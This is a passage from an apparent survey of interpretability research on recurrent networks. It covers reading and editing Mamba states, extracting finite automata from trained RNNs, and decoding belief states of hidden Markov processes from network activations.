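When prompted for what lies across the northern border of the US state where the Space Needle stands, Mamba-2 correctly answers "Canada". Under the state lens at layer 28, "Seattle" ranks first from the end of "Needle" to the last token, although the word is not in the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processes "its northern border", then returns to first place at the last token.

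We would expect this if the recurrent state stores the city while the residual stream processes the current word. However, Wang and Reid describe "Seattle" as the intermediate concept that the answer requires, which seems wrong. The U.S. state that borders Canada is Washington, and a model could get from the Space Needle to Washington without using the city. The trace shows that an associated concept persists, but not that it is a step in the reasoning.

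They also give a counterexample, a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald. "May" appears in the residual stream near the end of the prompt but never enters the state lens's top 100, and the model still answers "5". The residual stream starts afresh at each token, so the states must have carried whatever the model needed, perhaps "emerald", from which it worked out the month at the end. A concept's absence from the top 100 is therefore weak evidence about what the state contains.

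In a broader test, the researchers gave the models lists of 80 names (countries, first names, surnames and cities) and counted how many earlier names appeared in the top five at any layer. Over the last quarter of the list, the state lens recovered an average of 7.5 names for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2 and 5.9 for Mamba-3. The residual lens recovered 2.1 for Pythia, a transformer of similar size. These counts depend heavily on how many layers have lenses. Mamba-1 scored only 0.3 when just some of its layers had them. A state that recorded only "countries" might bring up a few common country names that happened to be on the list. Counting unlisted names of the same kinds would show how much of the result is memory for particular words.

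### Editing the state

Wang and Reid also edited the states, replacing one concept with another, to test whether the model outputs the new concept and whether it reasons with it, which the readings don't show.

They compared two edits. Let a and b be unit vectors for the old and the new concept. Coordinate exchange, which Gurnee and colleagues had used on transformers, expresses part of the state x as an amount of a plus an amount of b, and swaps the two amounts. Sign-guarded steering, the researchers' own proposal, is

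x′ = x + |x·a| (b − a)

Suppose a and b are at right angles. If the state has 3 of a and 1 of b, exchange gives 1 of a and 3 of b, and steering gives 0 of a and 4 of b, so both move the state towards the new concept, b. But if the amount of a is negative, the two can move the state in opposite directions. With −2 of a and 1 of b, exchange gives 1 of a and −2 of b, which moves the state away from b, while steering gives −4 of a and 3 of b, which moves it towards b.

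The researchers tested whether the model would output the new concept by using quiz-like prompts that end with a request such as "Name a country." If the model would have answered "Canada", they might edit in "Brazil", and they counted the edit as a success if "Brazil" rose from outside the ten most probable next tokens into the top five. They ran the same test on Nemotron 3.5, a larger hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers.

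| Model | Trials | Exchange, state only | Steering, state only | Exchange, state and residual | Steering, state and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 31 | 290 | 85 | 426 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 1 | 258 | 114 | 333 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 7 | 662 | 207 | 677 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 621 | 0 | 489 | 130 | 621 |

Random edits of the same size as the state-only steering edits never worked on Mamba-1 or Mamba-2 and succeeded at most 17 times on the others, so the direction of an edit matters. Its size matters too, and steering can make larger changes than exchange. When steering edits to Mamba-2's state were limited to a small fixed size, they brought the new concept into the top five in only 49 of 335 trials, although they improved its rank in 332.

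These successes are less surprising than they may seem, because the lens finds directions by measuring their effect on the model's output. Pushing along the direction for "Brazil" should therefore make "Brazil" more likely. The two-hop task is a harder test because it involves reasoning. The researchers edited an unstated intermediate concept and checked whether the model gave the answer that followed from the new one. For a question about Einstein's first name, they replaced Einstein with Newton, so the right answer became "Isaac". When they steered both the state and the residual stream, all three Mamba models and Nemotron output "Newton" instead.

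That result was typical. Steering both places gave the requested answer in 4 of 90 trials for Mamba-1, 6 for Mamba-2, 0 for Mamba-3 and 1 for Nemotron. The models output the edited concept itself in 55, 37, 74 and 73 trials, respectively. Exchange gave the requested answer in 6, 7, 6 and 15 trials, and when it failed, the model usually kept its original first token.

Sign-guarded steering of the state worked best on Mamba-3 when the researchers left the residual stream alone. The model gave the requested answer 16 times out of 90, including once when it would have given that answer anyway. In one of the 16 cases, the researchers steered the state from "elephant" to "snake", and the model's answer to a question about the animal's nose changed to "tongue". When they also steered the residual stream, the model answered "snake".

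Weak models are part of the problem. Without any edit, the three Mambas answered only 20, 25 and 27 of the 90 questions correctly, and a model that fails the original question may well fail the altered one. But another experiment also counts against a close link between what the lens finds and what the model uses. When the researchers removed up to ten lens directions at a time from Mamba-2's states throughout the middle half of the network, all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may have had the same information elsewhere, or it may not have needed those directions.

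### A table of stored pairs

A reading can be much more complete when the task is simple enough. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, trained small Mamba models on lists of pairs such as A 6 B 3 C 7. The model then received a key, such as B, and had to output its partner, 3. In a simplified version without gates or nonlinear functions, the useful part of the recurrent state is

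H = Σ v kᵀ

where k and v are the model's codes for a key and its value, and the sum runs over the pairs. Multiplying H by the code for B returns approximately the code for 3, provided that the codes for different keys are nearly at right angles.

A tiny example shows why the raw numbers look meaningless. Let A and 6 both have the code (1, 1), let B and 3 both have the code (1, −1), and halve the sum to keep the numbers simple. After A 6 B 3, the state is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). After A 3 B 6, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, −1). No entry of the matrix belongs to any one pair. But if one computes ½ vᵀHk for every value v and key k, the first state gives

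| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Value 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Value 3 | 0 | 1 |

which is the list of stored pairs. Koren and colleagues did the equivalent with the trained model's own weights. The raw state matrix looked random, and its projection onto the vocabulary closely resembled the true table of pairs. They compare it to a hash table, a data structure that stores entries under scrambled keys.

Because the codes are only nearly at right angles, pairs interfere with one another. For a state of D × N numbers, F pairs and a vocabulary of V tokens, the researchers derive an approximate chance of correct recall on a single query:

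p ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 log V))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs and 1,024 tokens, the formula gives an accuracy of about 35% when D and N are both 20, and about 95% when both are 40. In the second case the state has only 1,600 numbers, whereas the full table would have over a million entries. The accuracy of trained models closely followed the formula.

This is a whole-state reading in the strict sense, because the table gives the answer to every query the task allows. However, the model performs a single task, while in ordinary language a query can be almost anything. The theory covers the simplified model, and the full Mamba followed the same curve only after the researchers adjusted a constant to fit.

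### Recurrence over depth

Looped transformers have a different kind of recurrent state, because they run the same layers several times over each token before producing an output. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies two of them. Ouro runs 48 layers four times. When it was given the riddle about the boot-shaped country's currency, "Italy" was readable in the second loop and again in the third, but the average linear map from one loop to the next did not carry it across. Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro rebuilds the concept in each loop. Huginn, which they ran with 16 passes through a four-layer core, keeps its content readable throughout, as long as the lens targets no more than about two passes ahead. This persistence may not be memory, because Huginn also receives the encoded prompt again at every pass, whereas a Mamba layer does not receive earlier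 tokens again. When the researchers substituted the encoding of a different prompt, even as late as the twelfth pass, Huginn's output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests.

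## Networks trained on formal languages: the state as a state of an automaton

Nobody knows the correct meaning of a hidden state in a network trained on English, so researchers could not check the Penn Treebank and Mamba readings against a known answer. They can do so for a network trained on a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings of a's and b's in which b never occurs twice in a row. Researchers train the network to accept the strings in the set and reject all others, then compare its hidden states with the states of a machine that does this perfectly.

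### Automaton states as classes of histories

That machine is a finite automaton. It has a finite number of states and starts in one of them. After each symbol it reads, it follows a fixed table to either change state or stay in the same one. It accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. The automaton for the example language needs three states and starts in P.

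| State | What it stands for | Accepting? | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | no bb so far, last symbol not b | yes | P | Q |
| Q | no bb so far, last symbol b | yes | P | D |
| D | bb has occurred | no | D | D |

Two histories lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when each possible continuation is either accepted after both or rejected after both. This is predictive equivalence with accept and reject in place of probabilities. The histories a and ba both lead to P because the same continuations cause rejection after each. The history b leads to a different state because adding another b causes rejection after b, but not after a or ba. A language is regular if and only if its histories fall into finitely many of these equivalence classes.

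So each history's vector has one correct interpretation as an automaton state. If a network classifies every string correctly, it must give histories from different classes different vectors, because some continuation requires different outputs for them. It need not give equivalent histories the same vector, and could in principle produce a new vector for every history. Only experiments can show whether trained networks group the vectors of equivalent histories together.

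### From hidden vectors to an automaton

In papers from 1990 and 1991, Jeffrey Elman looked for grammar in whole hidden vectors. He trained simple recurrent networks to predict words in sentences from small artificial grammars, and found that the vectors fell into groups such as nouns and verbs. Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted complete automata in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). The basic method is to run the network on many strings, divide the resulting vectors into cells, treat each cell as a state, and record which state each symbol leads to.

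A network with two units is enough to show this on the example language. Let z be 1 when the symbol is b and 0 when it is a. The update is

new h₁ = z

new h₂ = 1 if 2h₂ + h₁ + z ≥ 2, otherwise 0

The network starts at (0, 0) and accepts a string if h₂ is 0 at the end. A trained network with smooth functions would produce values like (0.97, 0.04), so the vectors would form four small clouds around these points:

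| Cell | Vector | Some histories | Accepts? | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | empty string, a, ba | yes | cell 1 | cell 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | b, ab | yes | cell 1 | cell 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | bb, abb | no | cell 4 | cell 3 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | bba | no | cell 4 | cell 3 |

Cells 3 and 4 both reject, and each symbol leads from both to the same cell, so any continuation gives the same result from either. Together they form state D. Cells 1 and 2 both accept, but another b leads to acceptance from cell 1 and rejection from cell 2, so they must remain separate states, P and Q. The fourth cell exists only because unit 1 keeps recording the last symbol after the string can no longer be accepted.

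Choosing the cells is the difficult part. The four clouds lie at the corners of a square. Suppose we know that the automaton has three states, and we use k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, to find three clusters. K-means will join two neighbouring corners, but of the four neighbouring pairs, only cells 3 and 4 are safe to join. Dividing the space too finely creates too many cells. In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of each unit into equal intervals, which was manageable for their networks of eight units. With 50 units and two intervals each, there would be 2⁵⁰ cells, about a quadrillion.

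### Extraction by questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided fixing the cells in advance. They used the trained network as the teacher in L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown automaton. The teacher answers membership queries, about whether a given string is in the language, and equivalence queries, about whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton gets wrong.

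On the example language, L* begins with membership queries for the empty string, a and b. The network accepts all three, so the first proposal is a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The string bb is a counterexample. L* takes the ending b from it, and from then on tests every string both alone and with b added:

| String | Alone | With b added | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | accept | accept | P |
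| a | accept | accept | P |
| b | accept | reject | Q |
| ba | accept | accept | P |
| bb | reject | reject | D |
| bba | reject | reject | D |
| bbb | reject | reject | D |

Strings with the same pair of answers share a state. There are three different pairs, and adding more symbols to the strings produces no new ones, so the second proposed automaton has three states and is correct. L* builds it using only the network's answers, not its hidden vectors.

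Weiss and colleagues' algorithm uses the vectors for the equivalence queries, since it can't try every string. It builds a second, rougher automaton by dividing the state space into cells, starting with a single cell, and compares it with the L* proposal. Suppose the proposal has the states P, Q and D, but the vectors for the empty string and for b still share a cell. The two automata disagree, because in the proposal one of these strings leads to P and the other to Q. The ending b separates P from Q, so the algorithm runs the network on b and bb. If either answer contradicts the proposal, that string is a counterexample and goes to L*. If the network accepts b and rejects bb, both answers match the proposal, so the cell was too coarse and the algorithm splits it with a curved boundary around one of the vectors.

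Every counterexample found this way is a string on which the network differs from the proposed automaton. Each state of the final automaton therefore reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. The search stops when the two automata agree or time runs out, but their agreement doesn't prove that either one matches the network.

The method worked well on small regular languages. Weiss and colleagues trained two-layer GRUs with 100 units on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set from 1982. One of these grammars defines the strings of 0s and 1s that don't contain 000. They recovered the correct automaton each time in under two seconds. They then generated 54 random automata and trained a GRU or an LSTM on each. In 36 cases, the extracted automaton accepted exactly the target language. Cutting every unit's range in two, as in the 1996 method, often produced over 60,000 states and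 still had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

Some of the counterexamples exposed errors in networks that had seemed perfect. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the algorithm soon found that it also accepted "25.net". The algorithm did not extract a compact automaton from this network. After about three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to random.

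However, the method reveals less about hidden states than its accuracy suggests, because the L* automaton it returns describes the network's behaviour from outside. Weiss and colleagues could have returned the cell-based automaton, whose states are regions of vectors, but they found it was often less accurate. A correct extraction therefore shows that the network behaves like a three-state machine, but doesn't show that the network's vectors form three groups. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) applies the same method to transformers, which are not recurrent.

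### How equivalent histories come to share a vector

Training can bring the hidden states of equivalent histories together, even though the network can be correct without this. The best evidence comes from *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, in which van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a 100-unit network on parity, an odd-or-even task, using every sequence up to length 10. The network also worked on sequences a thousand times longer.

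Researchers extracted an automaton from the network throughout training, with one state for each distinct hidden-state vector. The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate branch for every sequence. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and once the automaton had become finite, the network was correct at all lengths. In each of the 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged, both vectors led to the same future outputs.

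Their explanation is that nearby vectors yield nearby outputs. Suppose two histories require the same outputs from now on, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other vector towards the first one also moves its outputs towards the right values, so gradient descent can reduce the error by merging the two. In their simplified model, a pair merges only if its target outputs agree on every continuation and

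C < N · G^(n−m)

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter history. G, which is below 1, is the scale of the initial weights, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. The right-hand side grows with m, so longer histories should merge first. In the experiments, mergers appeared only above a certain length.

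Many equivalent pairs never merged, so the final automaton had far more than the two states that parity needs, and van Rossem and Saxe had to reduce it to two with a standard minimisation algorithm. They found similar behaviour on tasks from randomly generated automata. These findings agree with a 1996 proof by Casey which, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), shows that a network that learns a regular language robustly must organise its state space to correspond to the automaton.

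### The clustering hypothesis

Many extraction methods assume that hidden state vectors with the same meaning lie close together. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) called this the clustering hypothesis and tested it on a much larger scale than earlier work had. They used 59 regular languages, five from earlier work and 54 from randomly generated automata with up to 12 states. Some of these automata produced an output in every state instead of only accepting or rejecting. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two versions of Elman's network on each language, in three sizes, and kept the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy. For LSTMs, they joined the output state and the cell state into one vector, so they read everything the network carries from one step to the next.

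They then ran 2,000 validation strings through each network and the true automaton side by side. This gave them about 10,000 hidden vectors per network, each labelled with its correct automaton state. To score a clustering, they measured how mixed the labels were inside each cluster. If cluster k contains n_k vectors, of which n_{q,k} belong to automaton state q, its ambiguity is

amb(k) = −Σ_q (n_{q,k}/n_k) · log(n_{q,k}/n_k)

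The base of the logarithm is the number of automaton states, so a cluster's ambiguity ranges from 0, if all its vectors belong to one state, to 1, if they are spread evenly over all the states. The overall score is the average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size. For example, if a two-state language has one cluster of 90 vectors, all from one state, and another of 10 vectors, half from each state, the score is (90 × 0 + 10 × 1)/100 = 0.1.

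Two of the methods in the table are linear classifiers, which learn from the correct labels and can draw only flat boundaries. The other three look for groups without using the labels.

| Method | Uses labels? | Networks with zero ambiguity, of 1,350 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | yes | 1,003 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 1,235 |
| k-means, 8 clusters per automaton state | no | 783 |
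| OPTICS, which looks for dense regions | no | 16 |
| Mean shift, finest setting | no | 1,331 |

Logistic regression, which uses flat boundaries, classified every sampled vector correctly in 91% of the networks. This is strong evidence that the automaton state can be read from the whole vector, because flat boundaries would not separate arbitrary labels perfectly when there are thousands of vectors and far fewer coordinates.

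Mean shift has the highest count, but its result means much less because at this setting it found up to 1,500 clusters among roughly 2,500 vectors, and a cluster with a single vector always has zero ambiguity. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge this. The k-means result is more useful because its clusters are large enough to summarise the vectors in them. The average ambiguity was only 0.018, although it reached 0.67 in the worst network. k-means still needed several times as many clusters as the automaton had states, for much the same reason as in the two-unit network, where one state occupied two corners. When a clustering was perfect, the extracted automaton had surplus states and could be minimised to the correct one.

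Among the network types, GRUs were the easiest to read, with both linear classifiers perfect in 88% of cases. Elman networks with ReLU, an activation function without an upper limit, had the highest average ambiguity.

Comparing trained networks with untrained ones helps show how much of this structure training produced, and the difference can be small. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) clustered the activations of small transformers trained on a random process with four hidden states. In the easiest setting, the error in the recovered transitions was 0.114 for trained networks and 0.120 for untrained ones. Muškardin and colleagues report no such control, but they followed three recurrent networks through training and found that ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.96, so training evidently contributed a good deal to the structure in those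 three.

A more recent extraction method relies on the same hypothesis. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) started from a tree of observed histories and merged those whose hidden vectors pointed in similar directions, as long as the network accepted both or rejected both. The resulting automata agreed with the networks on all test strings for the seven Tomita grammars. They also agreed when the inputs were decimal numbers, with the positive and negative ranges standing for the two letters. The researchers gave the method these ranges, so it did not have to discover them.

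### A state-space model that behaves correctly without clear clusters

One experiment seems to contradict the hypothesis. In *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning*, Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito (2026) trained linear state-space models to imitate small controllers from SYNTCOMP, a benchmark collection. These models were simpler than Mamba because their update, x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, used the same matrices at every step. One model gave the right output at every step of every test sequence, but clusters of its hidden vectors only partly matched the controller's states, with an agreement of 0.414 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

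Fishell and colleagues conclude that the model imitates the controller without acquiring its symbolic structure, but their evidence doesn't quite establish this. They clustered the vectors along only the two directions of greatest variation, and states that overlap there may be well separated in other directions. Their score also falls when one automaton state is split across several clusters, even though such a split is harmless. And if the model's outputs are right on every continuation, it can't have given the same vector to histories that lead to different states. A linear classifier on the full vector, like those in the earlier study, would show whether the states are separable.

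Clusters will probably still be looser in such a model. Because the update is linear and A never changes, x_t is a sum with one term for each past input, and an input can cancel or alter the effect of another only by adding its own term. The threshold in the two-unit network sends every string containing bb to one of two points. A fixed linear update cannot do this, so more of the sorting is left to the readout.

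Linear models cannot track the states that some tasks require. *M²RNN* (2026) reviews a proof that linear recurrent models with a fixed or diagonal transition matrix cannot track arbitrary reorderings of five objects. An automaton can do this with 120 states, one for each order. Fishell and colleagues prove that a linear state-space model can represent any finite automaton, but the input in their construction encodes both the automaton's current state and the next symbol, so something outside the linear update has to combine the two first.

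### Nested languages and English

No finite automaton can recognize a language with unlimited nesting. One such language consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The continuation bbb completes the string after aaa but not after aaaa, so each number of a's belongs to a different class, and there are infinitely many classes. This language is context-free, meaning a grammar can generate it with rules that each replace a single symbol, regardless of what surrounds it. Here the rules replace S with aSb or with nothing. The language of balanced parentheses is also context-free.

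A network could handle the a's and b's with a single unit that halves its value for each a and doubles it for each b. Starting from 1, three a's take it to 1/8 and three b's bring it back. Each value gives the exact number of b's still due, but the values 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 get closer and closer together as they approach zero, so any region that reaches down to zero contains infinitely many different states. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks that learn to predict such languages through the way the activations move, whereas for a regular language fixed regions can serve as the states. The whole vector can still be read in these networks, as a position on a scale rather than as membership in a cluster.

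Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on balanced parentheses up to 11 levels deep. K-means, with up to 100 clusters, produced automata that only roughly followed the rule to a depth of three and accepted some unbalanced strings. The query method reached a depth of eight, gaining about one level with each counterexample. In 2024, Muškardin's group extended their study to context-free languages and found that clustering accuracy fell substantially. They warned that clustering is not a reliable abstraction for networks used in tasks like natural language processing.

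The warning is an inference from artificial languages, but there is no obvious reason English would be easier. English has nested clauses and a vocabulary of thousands of words instead of two letters. It has no true automaton, so a researcher could not calculate the ambiguity of a clustering or discover that k-means needs eight clusters per state.

The network may not follow the grammar. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) found that LSTMs performed well on context-free languages without learning the underlying rules. Comparing such a network's vectors with the correct grammar would test the wrong reading. Similarly, one could not predict from the correct rule for email addresses that the LSTM will accept "25.net".

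## Networks trained on known random processes: the state as a belief

The symbols a finite automaton has read determine which state it is in. When the data are partly random, the symbols seen so far usually leave several states of the underlying process possible, and the best a predictor can do is give each one a probability. Some researchers have trained networks on random processes they designed themselves, so that they can calculate the correct probabilities after any sequence and look for them in the network's activations.

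### Hidden Markov models and beliefs

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence from causes that an observer never sees. At each step, it emits a symbol and either moves to another cause or keeps the current one, with probabilities that depend only on the current cause. Textbooks call these causes "hidden states", which are easy to confuse with the hidden state of a recurrent network.

In the boiler log example, suppose the residents are either home or away. The boiler runs in a given hour with probability 0.8 if they are home and 0.2 if they are away. From one hour to the next, their situation stays the same with probability 0.9. Someone who has only the log can't be sure whether they are home, but can calculate how likely it is. The belief state, or belief, is the list of probabilities for all the causes, given everything observed so far.

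Say the belief starts at 0.5 for each cause, and the first entry is 1 (the boiler ran). Multiplying each probability by the chance of a 1 gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for home and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for away. Dividing by their total, 0.5, gives 0.8 and 0.2. The residents may then leave or return, so the probability that they are home in the next hour is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second entry changes it again:

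| Log so far | Probability of home | Probability that the boiler runs next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.644 |
| 1, 1 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 1, 0 | 0.433 | 0.460 |

In general, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the model, starting from cause i, emits x and moves to cause j. If η is the belief, written as a row of numbers, and **1** is a column of ones, then

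new η = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

### Why the belief is enough

The probability of any continuation w = w₁w₂…w_n is

P(w | η) = η T⁽ʷ¹⁾ T⁽ʷ²⁾ … T⁽ʷⁿ⁾ **1**

The past enters this formula only through η, so two histories that produce the same belief are predictively equivalent. For example, the boiler runs in both of the next two hours with probability 0.592 if the residents are home now and 0.052 if they are away. If the belief is 0.74 for home and 0.26 for away, the probability is 0.74 × 0.592 + 0.26 × 0.052 = 0.452. Different beliefs can also be equivalent if the model has more causes than it needs, for instance if it separates "home, reading" from "home, cooking" although the boiler behaves identically in both.

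Because the formula is linear in η, a belief halfway between two others gives every future a probability halfway between theirs, and nearby beliefs give each future similar probabilities. The classes of an automaton don't allow for degrees of similarity, since two histories are either in the same class or not. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that in a deterministic automaton, the belief always gives probability 1 to one state and 0 to the rest.

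In that special case the total is always 1, so the update needs no division and a linear recurrent network can perform it. According to the paper, when there is real uncertainty, a linear network cannot keep a stable belief without rescaling it at each step, unless the cause can be identified from the data often enough. If each entry in the boiler log had a probability of about one half, the unscaled numbers would shrink to around 10⁻³⁰ after a hundred entries.

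### Replacing causes with predictions

The boiler model assumes causes that we can't confirm from the log. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, proposed describing a system's state with checkable predictions instead. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a list of predictions from which one can calculate the prediction for every other test. The boiler model needs only one, the probability p that the boiler runs next. The probability that the residents are home is then (p − 0.2)/0.6, so p = 0.644 gives back 0.74.

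Their example has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random, or leaves it in place if an end blocks the move. The action "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is 1 only when a reset finds the system already there. Immediately after a reset, another reset always gives a 1. After one or two floats, the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. A record of the last few steps isn't always enough to calculate this probability, because the last reset may have happened earlier. The prediction for an immediate reset doesn't distinguish one float from two, but adding the prediction for "float, then reset" does. The two predictions are (0.5, 0.5) after one float and (0.5, 0.375) after two.

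Littman and colleagues proved that when the calculations are linear, the number of tests needed is never more than the number of causes. Each test has a list of probabilities, one from each of the n causes. At most n of these lists can be linearly independent, so once the chosen tests have as many independent lists as possible, every other test's list is a weighted sum of theirs.

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, trace many independent inventions of this idea, going back to 1971. They also prove that if a state is sufficient for predicting the next observation, and the next state can always be calculated from the present one and the new observation, then the state is sufficient for predicting the whole future. So if a recurrent network predicts the next token perfectly at every step, its complete recurrent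 state must contain everything relevant to later tokens, even when the next prediction alone doesn't reveal all of it.

Real training is imperfect, and Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive-State Decoders*, tried to help it along. They added a second term to the training loss:

total loss = L + λ Σ_t ‖F(h_t) − (x_{t+1}, …, x_{t+k})‖²

L is the loss on the main task, F is an affine decoder (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The penalty pushes the hidden state to contain a forecast of the next k observations, with k usually between 2 and 10. It often improved performance on prediction and control tasks with both LSTMs and GRUs, although some values of λ made results worse for every k. Because the penalty uses squared error, the decoder learns to predict the average value of each future observation. Like separate forecasts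 for each of the next few words, these averages do not record which observations occur together.

### Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested whether belief states appear without any such penalty. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and transformers to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens. Each recurrent network had four layers of 64 units. For every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, the researchers joined the activations of all four layers into one vector a. They then looked for a single affine map that worked for all the sequences:

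belief ≈ aL + b

This is a whole-state reading, because the matrix L may draw on every unit.

The simplest process, Mess3, has three causes and three letters. At each step it keeps its cause with probability 0.9 or switches to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the current cause's letter with probability 0.85, or each of the other letters with probability 0.075. Without any evidence, the belief is one third for each cause, and after the letter a it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one cause. The points that Mess3 can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

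The Bloch Walk process has four tokens. No hidden Markov model with finitely many causes can generate it, but a model using the mathematics of a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can. A qubit's state is a point in a ball, and every point on the surface represents certainty, whereas a triangle of beliefs over three causes has only three such points, its corners. For this process, the beliefs stay in a flat disc through the ball, so two numbers (x, z) describe them. The belief starts at (0, 0) and moves to (0, 0.27) after token 0.

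Even quantum models cannot generate the Moon process if they are finite in size. A vector of three numbers can generate it with the same update formula as a hidden Markov model, but those numbers are not probabilities of causes. The term "post-quantum" comes from hypothetical physical theories with looser rules than quantum mechanics.

These labels describe the smallest model that could generate the data. The networks run on ordinary computers, and the data are ordinary random sequences. A network's activations are continuous, so it can store the two coordinates of a point in a disc as easily as two probabilities. Riechers and colleagues point out that such networks do not replace quantum computers, because simulating N qubits can take up to 2²ᴺ numbers.

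To check the geometry, they calculated the similarity in direction between every pair of correct beliefs, and between the same pairs as decoded from the network. They did the same with the beliefs of a classical approximation that predicts from the last three tokens. An R² of 1 would mean perfect agreement. These are the results for the LSTMs and transformers:

| Process | Smallest model | R² for its beliefs | R² for the classical approximation |
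|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | three causes | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | one qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | three numbers, post-quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

In all four kinds of network, the affine map also had a lower error for the smallest model's beliefs than for the approximation's. Untrained networks gave poor fits, so the pattern comes from training and not just from having 256 numbers to fit with.

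### What the fits leave open

The comparison with the classical approximation is weaker evidence than it looks. Once three tokens have appeared, the approximation's "belief" is just a record of which three they were. For the Bloch Walk, that record has 64 coordinates, one of them 1 and the others 0. The poor fit shows that the networks do not store this record in linear form, but a better classical model might have fitted much better. The claim that no finite classical model exists also concerns sequences of unlimited length. There are only 87,380 Bloch Walk sequences of one to eight tokens, so a model with a separate state for each would work perfectly over that range, though it would be far less compact than two numbers.

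A more serious problem is that the next-token probabilities in these three processes already determine the belief. In the Bloch Walk, token 0 has probability 0.25 + 0.069z and token 1 has probability 0.25 − 0.069z, and the probabilities of the other two tokens depend on x in the same way. The network's output layer is an affine map from its last layer to the logarithms of these probabilities, apart from a shared constant. Over this range, the difference between the logarithms for tokens 0 and 1 is almost exactly proportional to z. So in any network that predicts the next token accurately, an affine map from the last layer must recover the belief with very little error. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent for Mess3. The same is true of the Moon process.

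Riechers and colleagues included a fourth process, FRDN, that avoids this problem. It has only two tokens, so the next-token prediction is one number, while the belief takes three. All four kinds of network again gave low errors. This is better evidence that the networks carry more than the next-token prediction, but the test is small because one of the two tokens resets the belief completely, so sequences of up to eight tokens lead to at most 16 different beliefs.

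None of these results involved an intervention. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, showed why that matters, using a transformer trained on Mess3. They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares and another by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They then edited the activations along each probe's directions and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for the new belief.

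| Probe | Error in decoding the belief | Error after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

The probe that decoded the belief 42 times more accurately was about 110 times worse at changing it. The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. Along one principal direction of the activations, the weight is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

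where c is the direction's covariance with the belief, v is its variance, n is the number of samples and λ is the penalty. Suppose a direction barely varies, with v = 10⁻⁸, and has a tiny covariance of 10⁻⁷. With no penalty its weight is 10. If λ/n is 0.001, its weight falls to 0.0001, while a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 hardly changes. Ordinary least squares can therefore decode the belief from faint traces that the network ignores. Riechers and colleagues' method also discards the faintest directions, but they chose the cutoff by how well the map predicted beliefs, so it carries no guarantee about interventions.

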